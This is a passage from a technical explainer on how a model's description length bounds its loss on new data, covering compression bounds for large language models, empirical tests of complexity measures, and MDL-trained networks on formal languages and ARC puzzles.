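Running time can also grow while the description stays short. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising the next-token loss is enough to find a recurrent network whose output no test of limited size can distinguish from real text when it examines k tokens at a time. The network's size grows only polynomially with k, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially, which allows enough time to factor the numbers in the earlier example.

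### What to report

Because time and length can trade off steeply, a comparison of two generative models should report their description length, sampling time and scoring time at the same loss. One can train several sizes of each model and compare those whose losses match. Otherwise, a model may be smaller and faster only because it predicts worse.

Suppose two networks both reach a loss of 3 bits per token:

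| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Training tokens | 2 billion | 10 billion |
| Description length | 10 megabytes | 25 megabytes |
| Operations to rebuild the network from its description | 1.2 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^18 |
| Operations to score a billion tokens | 2 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^17 |

A is simpler than B by 15 megabytes in description length. It is also simpler by Levin's measure, because B's savings in time are worth only a bit or two. But if rebuilding and scoring together are limited to 10^19 operations, only B qualifies. B also takes a tenth of the computation to run. Which model comes out ahead therefore depends on the measure, and a report that gave only one of these figures would hide this from the reader.

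Sampling time needs to be listed separately from scoring time because the two may differ greatly. An autoregressive model can score all the tokens of a text in parallel but has to generate them one after another. A diffusion model that takes 50 denoising steps runs its network 50 times to generate each image, and scoring an image also takes many runs. A GAN generates an image in one run but has no scoring time to report.

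Computing time also depends on the task. A model can write quickly from left to right if each next-token probability is quick to compute. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that even then, it can be hard to find the most probable complete text, or to sample exactly from the texts that meet some condition, such as ending with a given word.

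## From a description length to a guarantee on new data

A model's description length gives an upper bound on its loss on new data. The short proof formalises the argument that few models can have short descriptions, so one of them is unlikely to fit the data well by luck.

### A model fixed in advance

Suppose that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, as an error rate does, and that the n training examples are independent draws from one source. A model's true loss is its average loss over everything the source could produce. If someone fixes the model before seeing the data, its average loss on the n examples will probably be close to its true loss. Hoeffding's inequality puts a number on this. The probability that the true loss is higher than the measured loss by t or more is at most

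e^(−2nt²).

With 60,000 examples and t = 0.01, this is e^(−12), or about 6 in a million.

The inequality doesn't cover a trained model, because training picks the model that fits the data. Suppose we write down all 1,024 possible guesses for ten coin tosses. One of them will match the tosses exactly, but it is no more likely than the others to match the next ten. Similarly, if we choose the best of many models after seeing the data, its loss on that data tends to be lower than its loss on new data.

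### Sharing out the chance of failure

The remedy is to make the inequality hold for all models at once, so that it also holds for whichever one training picks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the proof in full:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a prefix code for models. It gives model M a description length of L(M) bits.
2. Choose a total probability of failure δ, such as 0.01, and allow model M a share of it equal to δ × 2^(−L(M)).
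3. For each model, choose the t at which Hoeffding's limit equals that share. Solving e^(−2nt²) = δ × 2^(−L(M)) gives t = √((L(M) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).
4. Add up the shares. The probability that the inequality fails for at least one model is at most their sum. By the Kraft inequality, the values of 2^(−L(M)) add up to at most 1, so the sum is at most δ.

The last step depends on the Kraft inequality, which Shalev-Shwartz proves briefly in *Introduction to Machine Learning (67577) Lecture 5*. If we toss a fair coin until the outcomes spell out a codeword, the probability of stopping at a particular codeword of length L is 2^(−L). These are probabilities of different outcomes, so they add up to at most 1.

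So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

true loss ≤ training loss + √((L(M) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The square root is the largest generalisation gap that the bound allows. Here it is for 99% confidence:

| Description length, bits | Gap with 60,000 examples | Gap with 120,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

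If a 10,000-bit model gets 5% of its 60,000 training examples wrong, it will get at most 29% of new ones wrong. Doubling the data divides the gap by about 1.4. Extra confidence adds almost nothing, since going from 99% to 99.9999% raises the gap of 0.24 by less than 0.001. (The 99% refers to the draw of the training set. About one training set in a hundred, at most, would make the bound false for some model.)

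Beyond about 2.9 bits per example the allowed gap exceeds 1, and the bound is true but useless, or "vacuous". A network that has memorised 60,000 random yes-or-no labels needs a description of about 60,000 bits. Its training error is zero, and the formula allows an error of up to 0.59 on new labels, where the real error is 0.5.

The bound depends on the description length of the trained model, not on what the whole family could fit. Older theory used measures such as the VC dimension, the largest number of examples a family of models can label in every possible way. For the family of all Python programs this is infinite, so no fixed amount of data is enough to learn every program. Shalev-Shwartz's lecture shows that one can still learn them if the amount of data may depend on the program. By the formula above, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 takes about 140,000 examples for a 1,000-bit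 program and 1.4 million for a 10,000-bit one.

Any code will do as long as nobody adjusts it to the data. An unsuitable code makes descriptions longer and the bound looser, but it cannot make the bound false. Wilson's recipe is to train a model with any method, record its training loss, store the model in as small a file as possible and put the file size into the formula. Making the file's encoding prefix-free adds only about 2 log₂ L + 1 bits to a file of L bits, or 28 bits when L is 10,000. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained in 2022 by compressing networks. It limits the error on CIFAR-10 to 16.6% with 95% probability.

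The argument also works for descriptions of a research process rather than a set of weights. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies it to AI agents that run machine-learning experiments and score each attempt on the same validation data, which should make them overfit those data. If a message from a list fixed in advance is enough to reproduce an agent's final model without the validation data, the message's length limits the overfitting. A message of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 312 bits. With 50,000 validation examples, the gap between the model's performance on validation data and on new data is then at most 0.05, however many experiments the agent ran.

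Anyone with fresh data can get a much tighter guarantee from a test set. For a finished model, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between the loss on 10,000 held-out examples and the expected loss at 0.015 with 99% confidence, without using a description length. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, concede that a test set gives a tighter guarantee than their own bound, but argue that it gives no insight into why a model generalises. Bounds from description lengths can be justified in the same way, because they connect the loss on new data to a property of the model. They also use only the training data.

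### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the result from one model to a distribution Q over models. They replace L(M) ln 2 with the KL divergence between Q and a prior P fixed before seeing the data, and limit the average loss of models drawn from Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version:

average true loss ≤ average training loss + √((KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n),

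with the divergence in nats and the loss between 0 and 1. This divergence is also the net length of Hinton and van Camp's variational code.

### What changes for language models

Training tokens are not independent, a language model's loss has no upper limit, and the model may have billions of parameters. Each of these breaks the basic bound or makes it vacuous.

**Dependent tokens.** Treating each document as a single example avoids the dependence between tokens. But Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A useful bound then requires compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which badly degrades its performance.

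*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counts tokens instead, using the mathematics of fair games. After any given piece of text, the model has an expected loss over the tokens the source could produce next. The loss on the token that actually came next may be higher or lower, but the difference averages zero whatever came before. The differences therefore add up like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and known inequalities limit how far such a total is likely to stray from zero. With this method and milder compression, Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

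The method bounds the model's average loss if the source redrew each next token after the same pieces of text that were in the training data. It does not directly bound the loss on new documents.

Hoeffding's inequality requires the loss to have a finite range, but a model's loss is infinite if it gives the actual next token a probability of zero. Mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary bounds the loss. With 50,000 tokens and a one-tenth share for the uniform part, every token has a probability of at least 1 in 500,000, so the loss is at most about 13.1 nats. The mixing raises the loss by at most 0.105 nats on tokens that the model predicted well.

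A model with billions of parameters has a long description, but its training data is also long, and only the ratio matters. At 20 training tokens per parameter and three bits per weight, the description takes 0.15 bits per training token, or C = 0.104 nats.

Even so, the square root makes the bound loose. With a loss range of about 11 nats, the gap from the basic formula would be 11 × √(C/2), or 2.5 nats per token. The square root comes from assuming the worst case, in which the loss swings across its full range from one token to the next. Finzi and colleagues proved an inequality that uses the measured variation in the loss instead, which reduces the main term to 11 × C, or 1.1 nats per token.

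### The terms of the bound

For a vocabulary of V tokens, their bound on the loss of the smoothed and quantised model is

training loss of the original model + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

Σ measures how widely the loss on individual tokens varies around the level that the model's own probabilities imply. Finzi and colleagues illustrate the size of each term for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three bits per weight and 20 tokens per parameter, rounding C up to 1/9:

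| Term | What it accounts for | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | The model's description length, multiplied by the loss of random guessing | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Mixing in the uniform distribution | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap | The loss added by rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

The training loss in this illustration is about 2 nats per token, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most 3.8 on new data. A loss of 2 nats means giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 7 (as a geometric average), and a loss of 3.8 means about 1 in 45. Random guessing gives it 1 in 50,000. The bound therefore proves that the model learned a great deal that holds beyond its training tokens, but a far worse model than the one training produced would also satisfy it.

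Finzi and colleagues then measured the terms on the Pythia language models, using checkpoints at about 20 tokens per parameter and rounding the weights to four bits. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it failed to quantise properly. The bound improved with model size, but mostly through lower training loss. At four bits per weight, C ln V and √(2C) together come to about 2.0 nats for a model of any size, and only the two smallest terms shrink as the model grows. The variation Σ levelled off at about 0.27. Using that value in the illustration instead of 0.1 would add less than a tenth of a nat to the total.

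The bound would tighten faster if larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues estimated the description length from the loss curve instead, using the same subtraction as prequential regret. Their estimate grew roughly with the square root of the parameter count, so C would fall as models grew. Across the Pythia models, these estimates were longer than the quantised weights, and the fitted curves cross only at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The estimates also aren't guarantees, because the proof needs an actual code for the model and the subtraction doesn't give one.

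### Bounds from the requential code

The requential code records only the samples that a teacher accepted from a student's own output, and it is a real code for the student. Qiu and colleagues use its length in the bound of Finzi and colleagues, with the student's loss on the real text that the teacher trained on as the training loss. The student never trains on this text, which affects it only through the code, so the code's length limits how closely the student can fit chance patterns in the text.

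They compared the result with an idealised quantisation at four bits per weight that assumes no loss from rounding. The quantisation bound applies to an ordinarily trained model and the requential bound to a distilled student, so the comparison is between different networks.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the prequential bound was lower than the quantisation bound, and it tightened as models grew. A shorter description lowers the bound. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the terms C ln V and √(2C) add up to 2.0 nats at four bits per parameter. They add up to 0.64 nats at one bit per parameter, about the description length that Qiu and colleagues report for language models trained at 20 tokens per parameter.

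The difference was larger when every model trained on the same two billion tokens, because a quantised model's description length per token then rises with its size. On web text split into characters, the requential bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. At four bits per weight, C ln V and √(2C) would add up to 2.4 nats for the largest model, before including the training loss.

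Training a model of the same size, 247 million parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter gave a certified gap of 0.26 nats per character. This is not directly comparable with the 1.8 nats per token in the illustration, because a token usually covers several characters, and random guessing has a loss of 4.6 nats with the 96-symbol vocabulary used here, compared with 10.8 in the illustration.

Qiu and colleagues found that the prequential length per parameter falls as a power of the model's size once they leave out the smallest models. If this continued, C would approach zero and so would the certified gap. However, this extrapolates from a fit to five models, the largest of which is far smaller than today's commercial ones. The gap would also close slowly, because √(2C) only halves when C falls to a quarter of its value. For a vocabulary of 50,000 at 20 tokens per parameter, the smoothing term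 becomes the largest in the bound once the model takes less than about half a bit per parameter. Finzi and colleagues consider this term pessimistic and expect that a better treatment of the unbounded loss would make it smaller.

### Training on the same data again

The bound also changes when training repeats the same data. Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on 100 million tokens and computed the bound throughout. The training loss fell steadily, but the terms that depend on C rose faster after the first pass, and the bound was best after about one pass.

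This happens because every batch adds bits to the requential code, even on a second pass, while the number of distinct real tokens stays at 100 million. Suppose a model's code takes one bit per parameter after a first pass at 20 tokens per parameter, and three more passes double the code's length. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum of C ln V and √(2C) would rise from 0.64 to 1.12 nats, so the training loss would have to fall by almost half a nat to compensate.

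A bound from quantised weights can't reflect any of this, because its description length stays the same however many times the model sees the data, so a lower training loss always improves the bound.

This result predicts that training and test loss will drift apart, but it doesn't imply that training should stop after one epoch. The bound may penalise later passes too heavily because the code still includes what the network has forgotten. The true loss can keep falling after the upper bound on it reaches its minimum.

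### A guarantee on correct answers

Users rarely care about next-token loss. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive bounds on the share of problems that a model solves. They further trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, using rewards from a program that checked its answers.

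The sender and receiver already shared the base model, so only the changes to it counted towards the description length, and these had to be tiny. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher without this limit, then trained a student to imitate it. The student's changes to each weight matrix were restricted to 16 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The proof allows this because it limits only the length of the final model, not how people search for it. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy.

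A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, which the basic proof doesn't allow for. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used to pick each token as part of the input. The question, the random numbers and the weights then determine the answer, so the usual proof applies. They sampled 64 answers per question to estimate the average.

The guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above that of the base model. On the 456,285 maths problems, the penalty for the description length was 7–8%, which by the paper's formula means an update of less than a kilobyte.

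These bounds are much tighter than those on next-token loss, but they start from a model that was already capable. They also hold only if the base model did not train on the same problems, which is hard to verify because public maths questions often end up in pretraining data.

### What the guarantee covers

Most of these bounds apply to an altered version of the model, which may be quantised, smoothed or distilled, and give no direct guarantee for the original. Bazinet and colleagues show how to extend a guarantee to the original. They train a simpler model that has a tight bound, then measure how often the two models disagree on unlabelled examples that neither was trained on. If the simpler model's error is at most 12%, and the two disagree on at most 3% of new inputs, the original's error is at most 15%. They tested this on image networks and on two language models used to classify product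 reviews. The original needs no short description of its own, so the bound on its error doesn't show that it is simple.

A guarantee on next-token loss covers the prediction of one token at a time, after text that a person wrote. When a model generates a long passage, it continues from its own output, and a mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in the training data. Finzi and colleagues find it intuitive that good next-token prediction carries over to whole sequences, but they have no proof. They suggest that a bound on the quality of generated text may be more relevant than one on loss.

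Every proof assumes that the new data come from the same source as the training data. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail when the problems come from a different domain, unless labelled examples from that domain are available. With such examples, the description length no longer appears in the formula, and the guarantee comes from an ordinary test on the new domain.

A low loss also does not make a model's statements true. If nine out of ten texts in the source repeat a misconception, the model with the lowest possible loss will repeat it nine times out of ten and still count as excellent under the bound.

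## Testing whether models with shorter descriptions generalise better

The bounds in the previous section limit how badly a model with a short description can do on new data. They don't show that, of two models, the one with the shorter description has the smaller generalisation gap, since both gaps may lie far below their limits. Only experiments can show that, and careless ones can easily give the wrong answer.

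### What a fair test needs

Researchers usually train many networks, compute a complexity measure for each, and check whether the networks with lower values have smaller gaps between training and test performance. The networks need to have the same training loss, because otherwise a complexity measure might predict the gap only by tracking the training loss. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) noticed that when they stopped training after a fixed number of steps, some networks fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could predict the gap well. They therefore trained every network until its training loss reached 0.01.

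The comparison should also vary one setting at a time. Jiang and colleagues considered a hypothetical measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth and orders networks of the same depth at random. Across their whole collection, its rank correlation with the generalisation gap would be 0.36, about as high as that of some of the better real measures. The correlation fell to 0.11 when they compared only networks that differed in a single setting and averaged over all the settings.

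Finally, a report should give rank correlations as well as the usual linear one, because anyone choosing between two models mainly needs the order to be right. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so a few extreme points can greatly raise or lower it. Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients depend only on order. Kendall's is the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so a value of 0.68 means that 84% of pairs are in the right order.

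### Two large comparisons of complexity measures

Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, with three values for each. This gave 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and more than 10,000 with repeats and a second set of images. They tested over 40 measures. The table gives Kendall's coefficient for some of them:

| Measure | All networks together | One setting varied at a time |
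|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound (based on how much each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Path norm (total strength of all paths through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The true gap plus random noise of two percentage points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Networks with more parameters tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, not larger ones, mainly because deeper networks had smaller gaps. The spectral bound, which comes from a proven theorem, was an even worse predictor than parameter count. The best measure was sharpness, which depends on how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to about 10%.

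None of these measures is a description length in bits, but the PAC-Bayes bound and sharpness are close relatives of the variational code, which uses fewer bits for weights that tolerate larger changes. Their success is therefore evidence for the MDL view, though only mild evidence. Jiang and colleagues also tested how much information a measure gives about the order of the gaps when up to two of the settings are already known, and sharpness scored 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1.

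Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued against the averaging in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, because a theory of generalisation should hold in every situation it claims to cover and an average can hide complete failures. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, trained ten networks for each setting, and discarded comparisons where the difference in generalisation gap was within the noise. They then looked at the worst case for each of 24 measures, using 1.6 million comparisons on two image datasets.

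Every measure picked the wrong network every time for at least one pair of settings, so none beat a coin flip in its worst case. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, but nearly all failed to predict the effects of changing depth and width. Width was hard to test because widening these networks hardly changed the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 comparisons passed the noise filter. On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average when only depth varied, although Jiang and colleagues had found some that did. The two teams trained different networks, for example with and without dropout (randomly switching off units during training), so a measure's good score may hold only for the networks tested.

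Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that many measures also change drastically when the network's performance does not. For one network trained on clothing images, switching the optimiser from SGD to Adam at the same learning rate reduced the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, with little effect on the test error. They also examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, which use a real description length. The complexity term barely changed as the training set grew, on either the easy MNIST digits or CIFAR-10. Changes in the bound came from the training error of the compressed network, which was large and rose towards its test error. Tight bounds of this kind may therefore reflect the compression method more than the reason the original network generalises.

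The best measure in Zhang and Louis's tests was the probability that a network with random weights fits all the training labels. The negative logarithm of this probability is the length of a Bayesian mixture code for the labels. The measure ranked three image collections correctly by difficulty and followed the error as the training set grew. But they calculate it with an approximation for very wide networks, so it cannot reflect the effect of the optimiser or of what a real network learns in its hidden layers.

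### The theorem on prequential regret

Prequential regret, the prequential code length minus the final network's loss on the same labels, also starts from a code for the labels. Yang and colleagues have made the most direct test of whether it predicts the gap. In full, the theorem behind their use of it gives a lower limit on its average:

average regret ≥ I(θ; Y | X) + KL(source ‖ prequential code),

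where X stands for the training inputs, Y for their labels and θ for the trained weights. The first term on the right is the number of bits that the weights hold about the labels. If training is deterministic, this is the average description length of the network in a code that suits the source and the training program. The second term is the number of bits that the prequential code wastes by predicting worse than the source allows.

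The theorem holds only if the final network gives its training labels at least as high a probability as a fully informed observer could give them after seeing the weights. Yang and colleagues call this the interpolation-genericity condition. If 2^50 equally likely sets of labels would all have led to the same weights, the observer gives the actual labels a probability of 2^−50, so the network's total training loss must be at most 50 bits. Underfitting breaks the condition, but memorisation can too, because the observer can then infer the labels almost completely from the weights.

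Part of the theorem is true without the condition. If training is deterministic and both sender and receiver have the inputs, the labels determine the network, so any code for the labels is also a code for the network. The average prequential code length is therefore at least the network's average description length. With the condition, one can also subtract the final training loss from the code length. When that loss is close to zero, the theorem adds little to the bound that holds without the condition.

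Yang and colleagues then derive a guarantee on test error. They pool the training and test examples, split them at random, and describe a result by specifying both the split and the network. Converting an average into a statement that holds with 95% confidence multiplies the regret by 40, but describing the split is a larger problem.

Four examples can be split into two for training and two for testing in six equally likely ways. If a network gets two of the four wrong, the chance that both errors fall in the test set is one in six. After adding the bits that name the split, the guarantee excludes only outcomes with a probability below one sixth of a small number. Every possible outcome occurs in at least one of the six splits, so its probability is at least one sixth and the guarantee excludes none of them. The same reasoning applies to any number of examples and any regret, so the guarantee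 can never exclude a test error of 100%. Any evidence that regret predicts generalisation has to come from the experiments.

### The experiments on 639 classifiers

Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, using three depths, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes. Each of the 27 combinations ran 20 times, with four random seeds on each of five subsets of 15,000 photographs. They correlated the regret per example with the gap in loss and with the gap in classification error, leaving out networks that got fewer than 85% of their training labels right. The table compares regret with three rivals, whose figures come from a 2023 study by Kawaguchi and colleagues that used the same settings:

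| Measure | Pearson, loss gap | Spearman, loss gap | Kendall, loss gap | Pearson, error gap | Spearman, error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Information the weights hold about the training set | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Information the hidden layers keep about the input, averaged over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
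| Information in weights and layers combined | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The main comparison is between the regret, with a correlation of 0.92, and the only rival that measures the weights alone, with 0.25. The rank correlations are closer. For the gap in loss, the regret puts 84% of pairs in the right order and the average over hidden layers puts 82%. That average has a Pearson correlation of only 0.21 because its relation to the gap is far from a straight line, but it ranks networks nearly as well as the regret does. The regret has a clearer lead on the gap in classification error.

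For CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues trained 99 networks on all 50,000 photographs. They varied the depth, weight decay or dropout of one standard network and trained each version three times. The correlations were again about 0.9. The exceptions were the three underfitted networks with negative regret, which Yang and colleagues attributed to very strong weight decay. Since each version was trained three times, these outliers may well all come from a single setting.

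Weight decay this strong produces a small generalisation gap because the network learns very little, so a measure that predicts the gap perfectly could still rank a useless network highly.

### How much of the correlation is built in

The regret includes the generalisation gap by definition (see the section on prequential codes). Per example, each is a loss on data the network has not yet trained on, minus the final training loss.

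Regret per example and the generalisation gap both subtract the final training loss, which could differ between networks because Yang and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs, not to a fixed loss. If stronger weight decay raises one network's final training loss by 0.4 bits per label and changes nothing else, both measures fall by 0.4. They would then correlate even if description length had nothing to do with generalisation. Holding the training loss equal, as Jiang and colleagues did, would remove this effect.

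It would not remove the other overlap. When the training loss is near zero, the regret per example is the network's loss on unseen data averaged over the training set's growth, and the generalisation gap is that loss at the final training set size. If every network's loss on unseen data fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training examples, the average loss would be twice the final loss for every network, and regret would correlate perfectly with the gap whatever the networks' complexity.

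Yang and colleagues encode CIFAR-100 in 40 blocks. They encode the last block, about 6,400 photographs, with a network trained on the other 43,600, so the loss on that block is an ordinary validation loss. An obvious control is to subtract the training loss from it and test how well the difference predicts the generalisation gap. If it does as well as the full regret, then the regret predicts generalisation because it measures generalisation. The published comparison lacks this control, as it compares the regret only with estimates of information.

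The information in the weights correlates only weakly with generalisation, which supports the same conclusion. By the theorem, the regret is an upper bound on a similar quantity, the information that the weights hold about the labels. Yang and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the estimation method, which involves fitting a Gaussian to the network's weights. They may be right, but the rest of the regret consists of losses on unseen labels, which could produce the regret's correlation with generalisation on their own.

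The regret is still useful, because it needs no test set and is lower for networks that learn from few examples. It predicts the generalisation gap well on these two collections of photographs, but this is not yet evidence that networks generalise because their weights have a short description.

These networks are also classifiers that predict labels of a few bits each, not generative models, and Yang and colleagues leave language models and other kinds of data to future work. A language model that reads its training text once would need a different test, because it predicts each passage before training on it. Its training loss is therefore already close to its loss on new text from the same source, which leaves almost no gap to predict. The best evidence so far on such models is indirect. At equal loss, larger language models had shorter requential codes, which fits the observation that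 larger models tend to generalise better. The GAN rankings described earlier were based on the generator's smoothness, not on a description length.

### Training networks to have short descriptions

Researchers can also train networks to minimise their description length and test whether this improves generalisation. Jiang and colleagues caution that a negative result means little, because the measure may be hard to optimise, or ordinary training may already keep it low. A positive result is more informative if the training is otherwise unchanged.

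Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, using small recurrent networks as generative models. Each network reads a string one character at a time and predicts the next character. The strings came from artificial languages, such as the one in which every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network has to count to know when such a string ends.

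Lan and colleagues minimised the length of a two-part code. The part that encodes the network lists its units, connections and weights, with each weight written as a fraction. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits and 397/1000 takes 41. Small changes to a weight make the code length jump up and down, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. They instead used an evolutionary search, in which 125,000 networks mutated and competed over 25,000 generations.

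For comparison, they trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations, some with L1 or L2 penalties, which add up the absolute or squared values of the weights. The table gives some of the results on test strings:

| Task | Training examples | Accuracy, shortest description | Accuracy, best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a and b | 100 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Equal numbers of a, b, c and d | 100 | 68.6% | 99.8% |
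| Equal numbers of a, b, c and d | 500 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Balanced brackets | 100 | 69.9% | 10.9% |
| Balanced brackets | 500 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Addition | 100 | 100% | 74.9% |

(For brackets, accuracy is the share of steps at which the network gives every illegal symbol a probability below 0.005. For the other tasks, it is the share of correct predictions where the next symbol is certain.)

The evolved networks were small enough for Lan and colleagues to work out what each unit does. For six tasks they proved that the network is correct on every string of the language, including those far longer than any in training, which is a much stronger result than a good test score.

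A short description didn't help in every case. With 100 strings of a's, b's, c's and d's, the evolved network did much worse than the standard one. With so few strings, the extra counting would probably have saved fewer bits than it took to describe, just as 1,000 symbols were too few to justify a second-order Markov chain for a faint pattern. The search may also have missed the best network. The standard networks differed from the evolved ones in objective, search method and whether the architecture could be chosen freely, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the objective.

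Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, tested the effect of the training objective on its own. They built by hand an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, that perfectly handles strings of a's followed by equally many b's at any length. They then trained networks of the same architecture in 3,360 configurations. The best of these was trained on strings with at most 21 a's and was correct up to 72, but it failed from 73 onwards. Its accuracy on all lengths up to 1,500 was 77.3%.

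The hand-built and the trained network predicted the training strings almost equally well, so the choice between them depends on the penalty for complexity:

| Objective | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty (weight 0.1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty (weight 0.1) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

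Lower scores are better, so L1 and L2 rank the network that fails above the correct one, while description length does the reverse. The hand-built network relies on a few large weights, such as 127, to keep its count exact. The L2 penalty on 127 is its square, 16,129, but encoding it as a fraction takes only 19 bits. The weight 0.397 has a tiny L2 penalty but takes 41 bits. L1 and L2 penalise a weight's size and don't account for the information needed to specify it.

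Lan, Chemla and Katzir also varied the hand-built network's weights in two random directions and computed each objective at every point. Description length was the only objective for which the hand-built network was the best point in that area. They cannot rule out that a network outside that area has a shorter description and makes mistakes, though they consider this unlikely.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) extends the comparison to more languages. Training with L1, L2 or no penalty moved networks away from the correct solutions they started from, while minimising description length kept or found correct solutions. On one task, the network chosen by description length took 635 bits, compared with more than 1,400 with L1 or L2 and 2,890 with no penalty.

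These experiments support a narrow but strong kind of generalisation, from short strings to arbitrarily long ones that follow the same exact rule. The rule is simple in the chosen code, and the data contain little else. Natural text differs in both respects, and nobody knows how to minimise this kind of description length for a network with millions of weights.

### Solving puzzles by compressing them

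ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Many rules fit so few examples, so the answer depends on which rule the solver prefers.

*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) describes a program that searched for the shortest description of each puzzle in a language of grids and shapes. Given 30 seconds per puzzle, it solved 29 of the 400 training puzzles and 6 of the 400 evaluation puzzles. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) reports on a later version, which found a description that fitted all the examples for 102 of the training puzzles. For 91 of these, the description also gave the right answer for the test grid. Pruning the descriptions raised this rate. Some descriptions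 failed because they relied on coincidences that held in every example, and others because the test grid had several objects where every example had one.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) replaced the hand-made language with a neural network. The system, CompressARC, starts with random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, with the answer removed. The training loss is that of a VAE with a penalty on the decoder, so it approximates the number of bits needed to send the whole puzzle as hidden variables, network weights and corrections to the grids. The network then fills in the missing grid. A short description of the visible grids has to use the rule behind them, and the same rule produces the answer.

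CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles with 76,000 parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card. An ordinary network trained on a handful of examples would probably solve almost none.

A score of 20% doesn't by itself show how much the objective contributed. The sender and receiver share the network's architecture, so its design adds nothing to the code length, and a design that suits grids and shapes can contribute a lot. The puzzles test whether a model can infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. This differs from having a low loss on new data from the same source, because each puzzle has its own rule and CompressARC carries nothing it learns from one puzzle to the next.

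### New domains and shorter shortcuts

In the artificial languages, the shortest description was usually the correct rule, but with less varied training data it may not be. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the regret theorem) gives a version of the same counting language as an example. If the training data contain only strings of up to four symbols, the only positive cases are 01 and 0011. Listing those two strings can take fewer bits than a rule for comparing the numbers of zeros and ones, so MDL may choose the list, which rejects every longer string in the language.

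One study examined this question in language models that solve a problem in steps. A standard model writes all its steps into one growing text and can read everything in it. A recursive model opens an empty context for each subproblem, solves it there, and passes only the answer back.

On new problems from the training distribution, the difference should be small. Yang, Li and colleagues use a bound for models that make no mistakes on n training examples:

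error on new data ≤ (L(M) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

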